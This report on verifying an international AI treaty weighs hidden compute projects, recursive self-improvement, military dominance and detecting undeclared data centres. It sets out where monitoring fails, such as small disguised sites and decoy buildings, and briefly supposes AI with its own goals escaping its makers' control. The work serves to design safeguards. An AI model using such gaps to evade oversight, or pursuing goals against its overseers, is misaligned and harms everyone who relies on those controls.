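Hiding twelve times as many chips only about halves the wait. Raising the yearly rate of algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 16 shortens it by more, so a monitor assessing the danger of a hidden site should give that rate at least as much weight as the number of chips.

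The rate is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, about 2.5 times a year, the wait would be 5.7 years. But the comparison measures only how well a model predicts text, and they say a fuller account would include the tasks a model can perform and whether the gains depend on scale. Counting those tasks might raise the rate well above 2.5. Dependence on scale could lower it for a hidden project, because some methods help only in runs too large for it.

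The calculation also assumes that the hidden stock never grows or wears out, that the hidden project learns of every improvement immediately, and that its runs last as long as the declared ones. If it ran its chips for four times as long, its disadvantage would fall to 50 to 1 and the wait at f = 3 would fall to 3.6 years, although the longer run would use up part of the time saved. "Today's declared level" means what all 100 million chips could achieve on a single project. If five developers shared them equally, each would have a 40-to-1 advantage, and the hidden project would match any one of them in about 3.4 years.

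A hidden project might catch up much more quickly by starting with a copy of a frontier model. A government's own companies already have such models, and officials could copy one to the hidden site before the agreement took effect. Plan A's monitored data centres would have connections so slow that removing a model over the network would take decades, but this would not affect copies made earlier. With such a copy, the hidden project would start level with the frontier, but it would still have to improve the model with a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

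### Paced and halted development

Matching today's declared level gives a hidden project a lead only if everyone else has stood still. Whether they have depends on the agreement.

Under a paced agreement, declared developers keep advancing at a controlled speed. Suppose that algorithmic progress cuts compute needs threefold every year for everyone, and that declared computing capacity doubles every year while the hidden stock stays fixed. If both trends also held in the past, the hidden project starts about 3.0 years behind. Three years later it has improved a great deal but is 4.1 years behind, because the declared developers have the same new methods and eight times their original computing capacity. The chain therefore fails at the step where the hidden project gets ahead, and q is close to zero unless the project finds something that nobody else knows.

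This is why Plan A relies on more computing power for most of its progress and tries to hold back algorithmic improvement, since methods are information and tend to spread in a way that chips do not. The scenario also makes developers publish their research, so that no company or country can build a lead on a secret method. But publication can help covert projects too. In a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, researchers come close to a method that would let models keep learning on the job, which would be "a huge gift" to any such project. Still, a method that everyone learns at the same time also helps the declared developers, if the rules let them use it.

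An agreement that halts development removes that protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. If such a treaty froze declared capability at the level of 100 million chips, a hidden project with 500,000 chips and a threefold yearly gain would reach that level in 4.8 years. If it then kept working, it would become the most advanced project in the world, although the same project would be harmless under a paced agreement.

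A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since far fewer people would do research and test new methods at scale. If compute needs fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a 200-to-1 disadvantage would last about 13 years. A treaty that stopped large training runs but left researchers free to publish would help a hidden project much more than a treaty that also restricted research.

Under Plan A, the two governments pause in the mid-2030s at AI roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend several years working to make more advanced AI safe. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage, and he concludes that the deal should have achieved its purpose by then.

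The estimate that a hidden project would need more than ten years looks surprisingly long. In the same scenario without a deal, openly competing companies would reach superintelligence around 2030, at about the time the agreement takes full effect. The stated reason for the difference is that those companies would have had around 200 times as many chips. This is persuasive if AI research needs a great deal of computing power for experiments, but much less so if a capable model can find better methods by reasoning about them. Timing also seems to matter a lot, because an agreement that starts when AI can already do most AI research leaves a cheater with less to discover.

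Over a longer period, the number of possible cheaters would also grow. If hardware requirements fell threefold each year, a run that needs 500,000 H100-equivalents now would need only about 2,000 in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that falling requirements let more actors break an agreement and make enforcement harder. Alexander thinks deals that don't rely on trust become impossible once academic hardware can train dangerous models. But hardware that can reproduce an old model does not by itself give anyone a lead, so these small projects could be decisive, rather than just dangerous, only if declared developers had stopped long before.

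### Can AI research accelerate itself?

A modest lead might become a large one if AI systems speed up AI research, because each model would help to build a better successor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of opinion, quotes one of the main statements of this view, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that after a rapid "intelligence explosion", a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones.

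Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In a paper published the same month, Cunningham and colleagues set a more demanding test: whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

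Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing methods affect how easy it is to find new ones, and usually make it harder because researchers find the easy improvements early. In the second, better methods produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the combined effect has an elasticity above 1, meaning that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up the discovery of further gains by more than 1%. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless someone adds people or chips.

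To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself only if each point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

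Amodei's claim and this finding are compatible, because AI can already make research faster without the process being able to sustain itself. A hidden run should be judged by the stricter test of whether the process can sustain itself, because a project that cannot obtain more chips without risking exposure has to rely on feedback alone.

This matters for the catch-up table, which assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate. Suppose a hidden project receives no outside research and its own work initially cuts compute needs by a factor of three per year. With an elasticity of 1, it closes a 200-to-1 gap in 4.8 years, as before. With an elasticity of 0.8, each improvement makes the next one somewhat harder, and the project needs 8.6 years. With an elasticity of 1.2, progress speeds up over time, and the project needs about 3.0 years. These elasticities are illustrative. An elasticity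 above 1 would therefore make hidden projects considerably more dangerous, but in this example catching up would still take years.

Bottlenecks could slow a hidden project further. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labour, data, and compute for training, experiments and running models. A small, secret project would probably be short of all of these. AI might also become very good at improving AI benchmarks without becoming much better at other work, in which case the project's lead would give it little advantage outside AI development.

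If declared developers are still allowed to use AI to speed up their research, they can do so on a far larger scale than a hidden project can. The hidden project gains on them only if an agreement prevents them from using AI this way, or if it crosses some threshold before they do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe two extreme cases in *AI and International Security*, a paper by OpenAI staff. In one, capabilities improve gently as resources grow, so a small lead gives a small advantage. In the other, they improve abruptly, and being slightly ahead could be decisive. They do not claim to know which is right. The evidence so far does not rule out the abrupt case, but a cheater would need the jump to happen at a scale of computing that it could hide.

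### From a lead to dominance

Even a large and lasting lead in AI remains a lead in software until its owner applies it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two forms of military dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the owner's mercy. Between the United States and China, a decisive advantage would mostly require a strategic monopoly, because a country that can threaten nuclear retaliation can still respond. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats undermining that threat as a condition of decisive military advantage.

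Advanced AI might make a hidden run decisive in several ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, creating a "transparent ocean", and systems that can pinpoint mobile missile launchers on land. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and the US Navy would not yet have put the last of its planned Columbia-class missile submarines to sea.

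These possibilities are alarming, but they are hard to exploit in secret. An attacker would have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across an ocean and keep them working. It would then need to destroy nearly every submarine and launcher at about the same time, since a single surviving submarine could devastate many cities. Automated retaliation adds another danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that weaker states losing ground might find such systems attractive.

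Cyberattack suits a hidden project much better, because it needs few visible factories or weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists cyberwarfare that could completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate as one route to decisive advantage. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state might enter a confrontation unaware that an opponent had already secretly compromised its systems. Pruet and colleagues argue that advances inside a small data centre could uncover an adversary's secrets and be almost impossible to see from outside. They leave open whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries in such places.

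An attacker would still have to trust software it had never tested against the real target. If the attack left even part of a nuclear force usable, the target could retaliate. A leader who believed the software had a 95% chance of working would be accepting a 5% chance of nuclear war, and might well decide that the advantage was not decisive.

Scholars who doubt that AI will bring sudden dominance also point to the time that armed forces take to absorb new technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought states were rather unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on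 the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. Secrecy makes assimilation harder, because officers can't easily train with a system that their government denies having.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over a country that has only today's systems, but not over one that is slightly behind. A hidden project would therefore have to pull far ahead of its rivals. It is even less likely to gain a decisive advantage through economic dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that AI able to replace human workers could give its developer a large economic advantage, which might become lasting control. But millions of artificial workers need chips to run on, and a surge in output would attract attention.

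The strongest argument that a hidden run could be decisive is that rivals cannot respond to a project they don't know about. The usual responses to a rival's lead are to catch up, to strengthen defences or, in the extreme case, to attack the rival's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the pursuit of a monopoly could tempt other states to take preventive action while they still can. Unlike an open race, a hidden run could give them no warning until the first attack.

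The value of a warning again depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the other side would have vastly more chips than the cheater, in known buildings and ready for use. If it discovered the hidden project while it still controlled those chips, it could abandon the limits and quickly overtake a moderate lead. Under an agreement that had dismantled most of the world's AI chips, the other side would first have to rebuild factories, and a lead of a year or two might be decisive.

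The case for treating hidden runs as decisive is therefore weakest when declared development continues under a rising ceiling. It is much stronger after a long halt, especially if AI research has become self-sustaining and the parties have given up the means to restart. Even then, setting q = 1 requires confidence that the cheater could neutralise a nuclear power, which is the least certain step in the argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes among its open research questions what a decisive advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI would need to be to provide one.

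A hidden run could also cause a catastrophe without being decisive for its owner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, which may make using them to dominate rivals a fundamentally flawed strategy. A small team working in secret, with few outsiders to check its work, might build a system it couldn't control. That would harm everyone, including the cheater, even if the cheater had no lasting lead and no way around nuclear deterrence. People who support strict detection because of this danger need a separate estimate of it, because q covers only the runs that leave their owner in charge.

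## What it takes to find every hidden run

A hidden run is most likely to be decisive after a long halt, when even a fairly small secret project could pull ahead. Monitors therefore have to look for small sites as well as large ones. A satellite can photograph a huge data centre without anyone's permission, but finding a few racks of chips in an ordinary building takes sales records, legal powers of entry and people willing to talk.

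### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compare what monitors could find at sites of four sizes, starting with sites that nobody is trying to hide. Each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, so a site's power use can be estimated from its number of chips. They take their counts of data centres from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide above that power | Typical cooling equipment |
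|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | no separate estimate | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | air-cooled chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | ordinary air conditioning |

The range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval. It is probably too low because the data lack many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 MW, so that row shows only the limits that their other estimates imply.

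Satellites work well for the larger sites because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of rooftop equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior features. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they can only photograph the same equipment, and they need access to the other country's airspace.

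Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection degrades sharply below that. The figure rests on a single open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are a weak basis for a limit, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so even this method might work somewhat below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods. But no program can recognise a data centre from its exterior if it looks like another kind of building, such as a supermarket.

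Electricity records help narrow the search. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But at 10 MW, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals show the same pattern. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. At 0.1 MW, the pattern could come from any of a very large number of businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations. Monitors also need utilities to hand over the records, which in a rival country means the government has to agree.

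Tracing the supply chain depends less on the size of the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates it as very useful for international verification, even for clusters as small as 16 H100s, because even classified government projects probably bought their chips through channels that left records. But a sales record identifies the buyer and may not show where the chips are now. Epoch AI traced most frontier AI chips to an owner, but the data centres in its catalogue house only 15% of them. The catalogue includes only large sites, so a full search would locate more of the chips.

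Tracing works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, and monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If they did this from the first day of an agreement, they would only need to search for chips made earlier.

Informants are the remaining source, and they too are less useful for smaller sites. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 99.3% if 500 people know about it and 18% if 20 do. These figures are invented, and a government would choose its 20 people carefully. *An International Agreement* rates whistleblower programmes as very useful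 for international verification at every size, which looks too optimistic for the smallest sites.

Finding a site is harder when a government is deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining methods, and little of that is public.

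A large hidden project would probably need several sites, which improves the monitors' chances because they would need to find only one to learn that the other side was cheating. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the Plan A scenario would fill five sites of 100,000 or fifty of 10,000. If monitors had only a 10% chance of finding each of fifty sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one with a probability of 99.5%. The chances would not be independent, however, because the same agency would be protecting every site.

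### How low to set the threshold

Whether monitors need to find small sites depends on the agreement's compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets it at 10²⁴, a thousandth of the highest limit.

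The next table shows how long an undeclared site would take to reach each limit. It uses the draft treaty's assumption that an H100 completes about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in a low-precision format, roughly 2.5 times the rate used in this report's earlier examples.

| Size in H100-equivalents | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 117 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
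| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 320 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |
| 16 | 2,000 years | 20 years | 2 years |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheater needs either a site of about 100,000 H100-equivalents or more than three years of secrecy at a site of 10,000. Monitors have a reasonable chance of finding either with satellites. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site of 100 H100-equivalents can break the limit in four months. Such a site may be a single container, and monitors would have to search ordinary buildings to find it.

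The proposals with high limits on training runs are stricter about the size of clusters. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* for those above 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. Monitors would struggle to find an unlicensed cluster of either size, but its owner could not come close to 10²⁷ operations with it. The rules are useful for law-abiding companies, and missing a few offenders would do little harm.

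*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. It suggests that verifying only uses of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical, because frontier development is already near that scale. Lower thresholds would intrude on many more people, and sampling methods may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

The draft treaty sets a low limit on training because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system. The limit is 10²⁴ operations, below the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The margin is meant to allow for better algorithms. This applies worst-case reasoning to the size of the violation. The burden it creates is easy to overlook because a limit of 10²⁴ sounds like a technical detail,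 while a demand for 99% detection sounds strict.

### A treaty with a 16-chip limit

The draft treaty sets a very low threshold for training runs, so its central rule requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared data centre that is open to monitoring. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level above which training runs need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which they are banned. Very few private individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but many universities and small companies do.

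Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into declared data centres, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

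An appendix to the draft sets out a slower timetable for finding the clusters:

- On the first day, monitoring begins at clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- By day 10, it covers those above 1,000.
- By day 100, it covers those above 100.
- The remaining clusters above 16 take about two years.

According to the draft, covering most chips should be quick, since a few very large sites hold the majority of them. The last stages take the most work for the fewest chips, relying on sales records, interviews, undercover police operations and black-market monitoring. Foreign inspectors could do only some of this themselves. For small clusters, they would mostly check whether the other government had searched its own country honestly.

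Monitoring inside declared data centres would be continuous. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to check the declared results. Security features inside the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but the draft cites an estimate that robust versions are two to five years away. If the available methods could not show that chips were being used properly, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

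Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers would have to show the inspectors their code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. The draft includes safeguards against copying, but this access is still extraordinary for runs that are small by current standards. Llama 3.1 took about 38 times as much computation as the largest run that inspectors could approve without a special exemption.

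Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners than other data centres. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also weaken access to the places where a government would most naturally put a secret project.

The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites outside the declared system that one party suspects. The host government would have to grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors could watch the site and search departing vehicles while they waited. However, each inspection would need unanimous approval from an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would leave open whether the site was hiding a run, and a government might also use it to protect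 an unrelated military secret.

The draft modelled its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. No state has ever requested such an inspection.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year. That seems enough for following up good leads but is far too few for a search. If a country had a tenth of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, inspectors would need 50 to 150 years to visit them all. And most buildings that could house 100 chips are not data centres.

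### Restricting research

Even this treaty would weaken if research continued, because better algorithms would let smaller sites reach the same capability. *An International Agreement* assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, monitors would have to lower their threshold about tenfold every two years, and they would soon have to look for sites that no known method can detect.

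The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that make clusters harder to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Monitoring chips does little to help verify such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor. Monitoring helps more with the most important ideas, because many methods that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and testing them properly takes more chips.

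Monitors would instead have to watch people. Tens of thousands of researchers worldwide have the relevant skills, according to both papers, and the top AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff between them. The draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds many more options, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, AI systems that read all the code an organisation writes, review of papers before publication, lie detectors, international search warrants and sting operations. It warns that some of these aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Scientists have not established that polygraphs, for example, are reliable for screening.

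Some of these methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike those inspectors, who watch reactors, an AI inspector would read people's messages and notebooks to find out what they had been thinking about.

A ban could work fairly well even if monitors missed many violations, because most researchers and companies obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although it calls this speculative. The remaining effort might well be concentrated in secret state projects, which legal penalties and social stigma would do little to deter. Automation would also make a ban harder to enforce, because AI systems that can do research are easy to copy and much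 harder to find than human experts.

### Checking declared chips

At declared data centres, monitors can check a random sample of the chips. Suppose that a share f of the chips is in violation. A check of one random chip misses the violation with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A standard with detection probability d allows a chance of missing of 1 − d, so the number of checks it needs is

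n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f).

For example, if 1% of the chips are in violation, inspectors need 299 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The table applies the formula to a country with 10 million declared chips.

| Chips in violation | Share f | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
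| 100 | 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more checks, while catching a violation a tenth of the size takes ten times as many. A government could demand 99.9% detection of a 1% violation with 688 checks, less than a quarter of what it would need for 95% detection of a 0.1% violation. In a negotiation, a government that wants strict verification with a manageable number of checks should therefore ask for a high detection probability and accept a fairly high threshold for the size of violation that must be caught.

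The formula optimistically assumes that the operator cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that checking an offending chip always reveals the violation. If a check succeeds only half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. A declared site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so inspectors who looked only at current activity would have to finish their checks within that time. To catch a run after it ends, they need trustworthy records of earlier work or equipment that measures work continuously.

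Continuous measurement also has limits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak upper bound on how much undeclared computation a monitored machine could be doing.

### The weakest link

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Monitors have to establish that declared computations took place as described, that they obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheater will presumably pick the easiest check to defeat, so the overall probability of detection is roughly that of the weakest check.

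Using several methods on the same route can raise the chance of detection. If satellites have a 60% chance of finding a hidden site and informants have an independent 60% chance, both miss it only 16% of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of detection: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Only the last three could start with little preparation, and their effectiveness is hard to predict.

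A cheater could also combine small violations on several routes, so that each stays below the threshold but the total exceeds it. The paper's remedy is to set a lower threshold for each task than for the whole agreement, for instance half. Halving the threshold once to split it between declared and undeclared computing, and again to split it between the two tasks within each, leaves each task with a quarter of the original. Inspectors at declared data centres would then need 1,197 checks instead of 299.

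Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the search for undeclared sites is almost certainly the weakest part of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion and expect the monitoring of declared chips and of chip production to weaken less as thresholds fall.

### What it would cost in money

The International Atomic Energy Agency's budget is a rough benchmark for the cost of monitoring data centres. In recent years the agency has budgeted roughly €150 million a year for verification, or about €200,000 for each of the more than 700 declared nuclear facilities it monitors. Most of these facilities have no resident inspectors, so continuous monitoring of data centres would cost more per site.

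Suppose each site needs twelve inspectors, each costing $300,000 a year with travel and support. (Both figures are invented.) That is $3.6 million a year per site. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a site with 100,000 of them holds about $3.1 billion worth of chips, so inspections cost roughly 0.1% of the chips' value each year. A site with 100 H100s holds about $3.1 million worth, which is less than the cost of one year of inspections. This is a practical reason to move small clusters into shared buildings, as in the draft treaty, and another reason for governments to avoid very low thresholds.

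Switching chips off could easily cost more than inspecting them. If an H100 lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $17 of its price, or $1.7 million for a site with 100,000 of them. Two idle days would cost nearly as much as a year of inspections. Better monitoring technology could pay for itself by letting permitted work continue where inspectors would otherwise have to shut it down.

Finding chips with no known owner would add to the cost. The draft treaty suggests that governments could buy chips from owners who come forward. Buying a million would cost about $31 billion at the same price, although older chips should be cheaper. Rewards for informants would probably cost much less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid them just over $2 billion since 2010.

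## False alarms and what follows from them

Monitors who search ordinary buildings for a few racks of chips will sometimes suspect people who have none. Most of these false alarms do little harm individually, but there can be a great many, and a government that believes any hidden run could be decisive will find each one hard to ignore.

### Where to set the bar

Suppose monitors combine what they know about each site, such as its power use, cooling equipment and purchases, into a suspicion score. Innocent sites score 0 on average and hidden training sites about 4. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Monitors investigate every site that scores above a chosen bar, t. Their detection probability and false-alarm rate are then

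detection = Φ(3.97 − t), false alarms = Φ(−t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With the threshold at 2.33, monitors catch 95% of violations and flag 1% of innocent sites. If they lower it to 1.64, they catch 99% of violations but flag 5% of innocent sites. As with the plutonium balances, only better or additional evidence improves both rates, because it moves the scores of violating and innocent sites further apart.

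### Two violations among 20,000 sites

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but monitors would apply it to a very large number of sites. Suppose they screen 20,000, about the middle of the estimated range for data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, and 2 of these hide a violation. The table shows the results for four positions of the bar. (The rates are illustrative.)

| Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
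|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09% | 18 | 8% |
| 95% | 1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 19% | 3,800 | 0.05% |

At 95% detection, monitors catch an average of 1.9 of the 2 violations, but they also flag 1% of the 19,998 innocent sites, or about 200. Raising detection to 99% catches another 0.08 violations on average and flags 800 more innocent sites, or 10,000 for each additional violation caught. The IAEA's traditional 5% limit on false alarms is more manageable because the agency monitors only about 700 facilities.

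The example is optimistic because it assumes that a hidden site is on the list of data centres. A site disguised as something else belongs to a much larger group. Koopmanschap and Barten note that there are millions of mid-size commercial customers, which use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. If monitors had to screen 2 million buildings for the same 2 violations, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 20,000 innocent ones.

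*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year. At that rate, inspectors would need five years to clear the 200 false alarms in the 20,000-site example, even if the alarms were split evenly between the United States and China. A cheater could make this worse by giving some innocent buildings suspicious cooling towers or power bills, so that inspectors waste visits on them. Officials who have followed up a hundred false alarms may also not take the next alarm seriously, which would lower the real probability of detection however good the instruments are.

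### Checking again

Monitors can make alarms much more reliable by checking the flagged sites again with a different method. Suppose this second check also has a detection probability of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. It clears all but about 2 of the 200 innocent sites and confirms 95% of the 1.9 real violations, or about 1.8. An alarm confirmed by the second check is about 47% likely to be real. But overall detection falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, because both checks must detect a violation. A third check of the same quality would raise the probability that a confirmed alarm is real to 99% and reduce detection to 86%.

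Detection falls because a site is flagged only if it fails every check. Monitors could instead collect both kinds of evidence for all 20,000 sites and add up the scores, which would move the scores of violating and compliant sites about 40% further apart. They could then catch 99% of violations with about 10 false alarms, down from 1,000. This would require 20,000 additional checks instead of about 200.

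Adding detection methods increases false alarms if any one method is enough to raise an alarm. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods, including satellite images, customs data and inspections, and propose combining them like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one method covers the holes in another. Monitors would then miss fewer violations, but if each method independently flagged 1% of innocent sites and monitors pursued every flag, they would suspect about 1,900 innocent sites. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, meaning that monitors detect violations quickly and with high probability, but their definition sets no limit on false alarms.

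Independence is also hard to achieve. A cryptocurrency mine resembles a data centre in satellite images and electricity records, so a mine that triggers a false alarm with one method will often trigger one with the other. If the later check wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged innocent sites instead of 1%, 40 false alarms would remain, and each remaining alarm would have only about a 4% chance of being real.

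Even with independent checks, a government should not treat a surviving alarm as proof of cheating. If all 20,000 sites were innocent, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one failed both checks. Countries that expect punishment for any unresolved alarm would have less reason to comply, because they would probably be punished even if they complied.

### When any run could be decisive

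What a government should do about an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on what it would lose by ignoring it. With the earlier figure of 1,000 units for the loss from a rival's decisive advantage, the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is

r × q × 1000,

where r is the chance that the alarm is real and q is again the chance that a hidden run would be decisive.

| Alarm | r | Expected loss if q = 0.1 | Expected loss if q = 1 |
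|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 0.9% | 0.9 | 9 |
| After two checks | 47% | 47 | 474 |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an inspection costs 1 unit, withdrawing from the agreement costs 50, and attacking the site costs 300, mostly because the other side may retaliate. If q is 0.1, an alarm that has survived two checks justifies an inspection but neither withdrawal nor an attack. If the government sets q to 1, as the worst-case standard requires, the same evidence appears to justify an attack, even though the site is more likely innocent than not.

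This comparison leaves out waiting for another check, which would usually settle the matter. A third check would either raise the chance that the alarm is real to 99% or lower it to about 4%. Waiting is sensible unless the hidden project could succeed in the meantime, but a government that treats every run as decisive will tend to assume that it could. The standard was meant to govern how hard monitors look for violations, but the same assumption also affects how long the government thinks it can safely wait once they find something suspicious.

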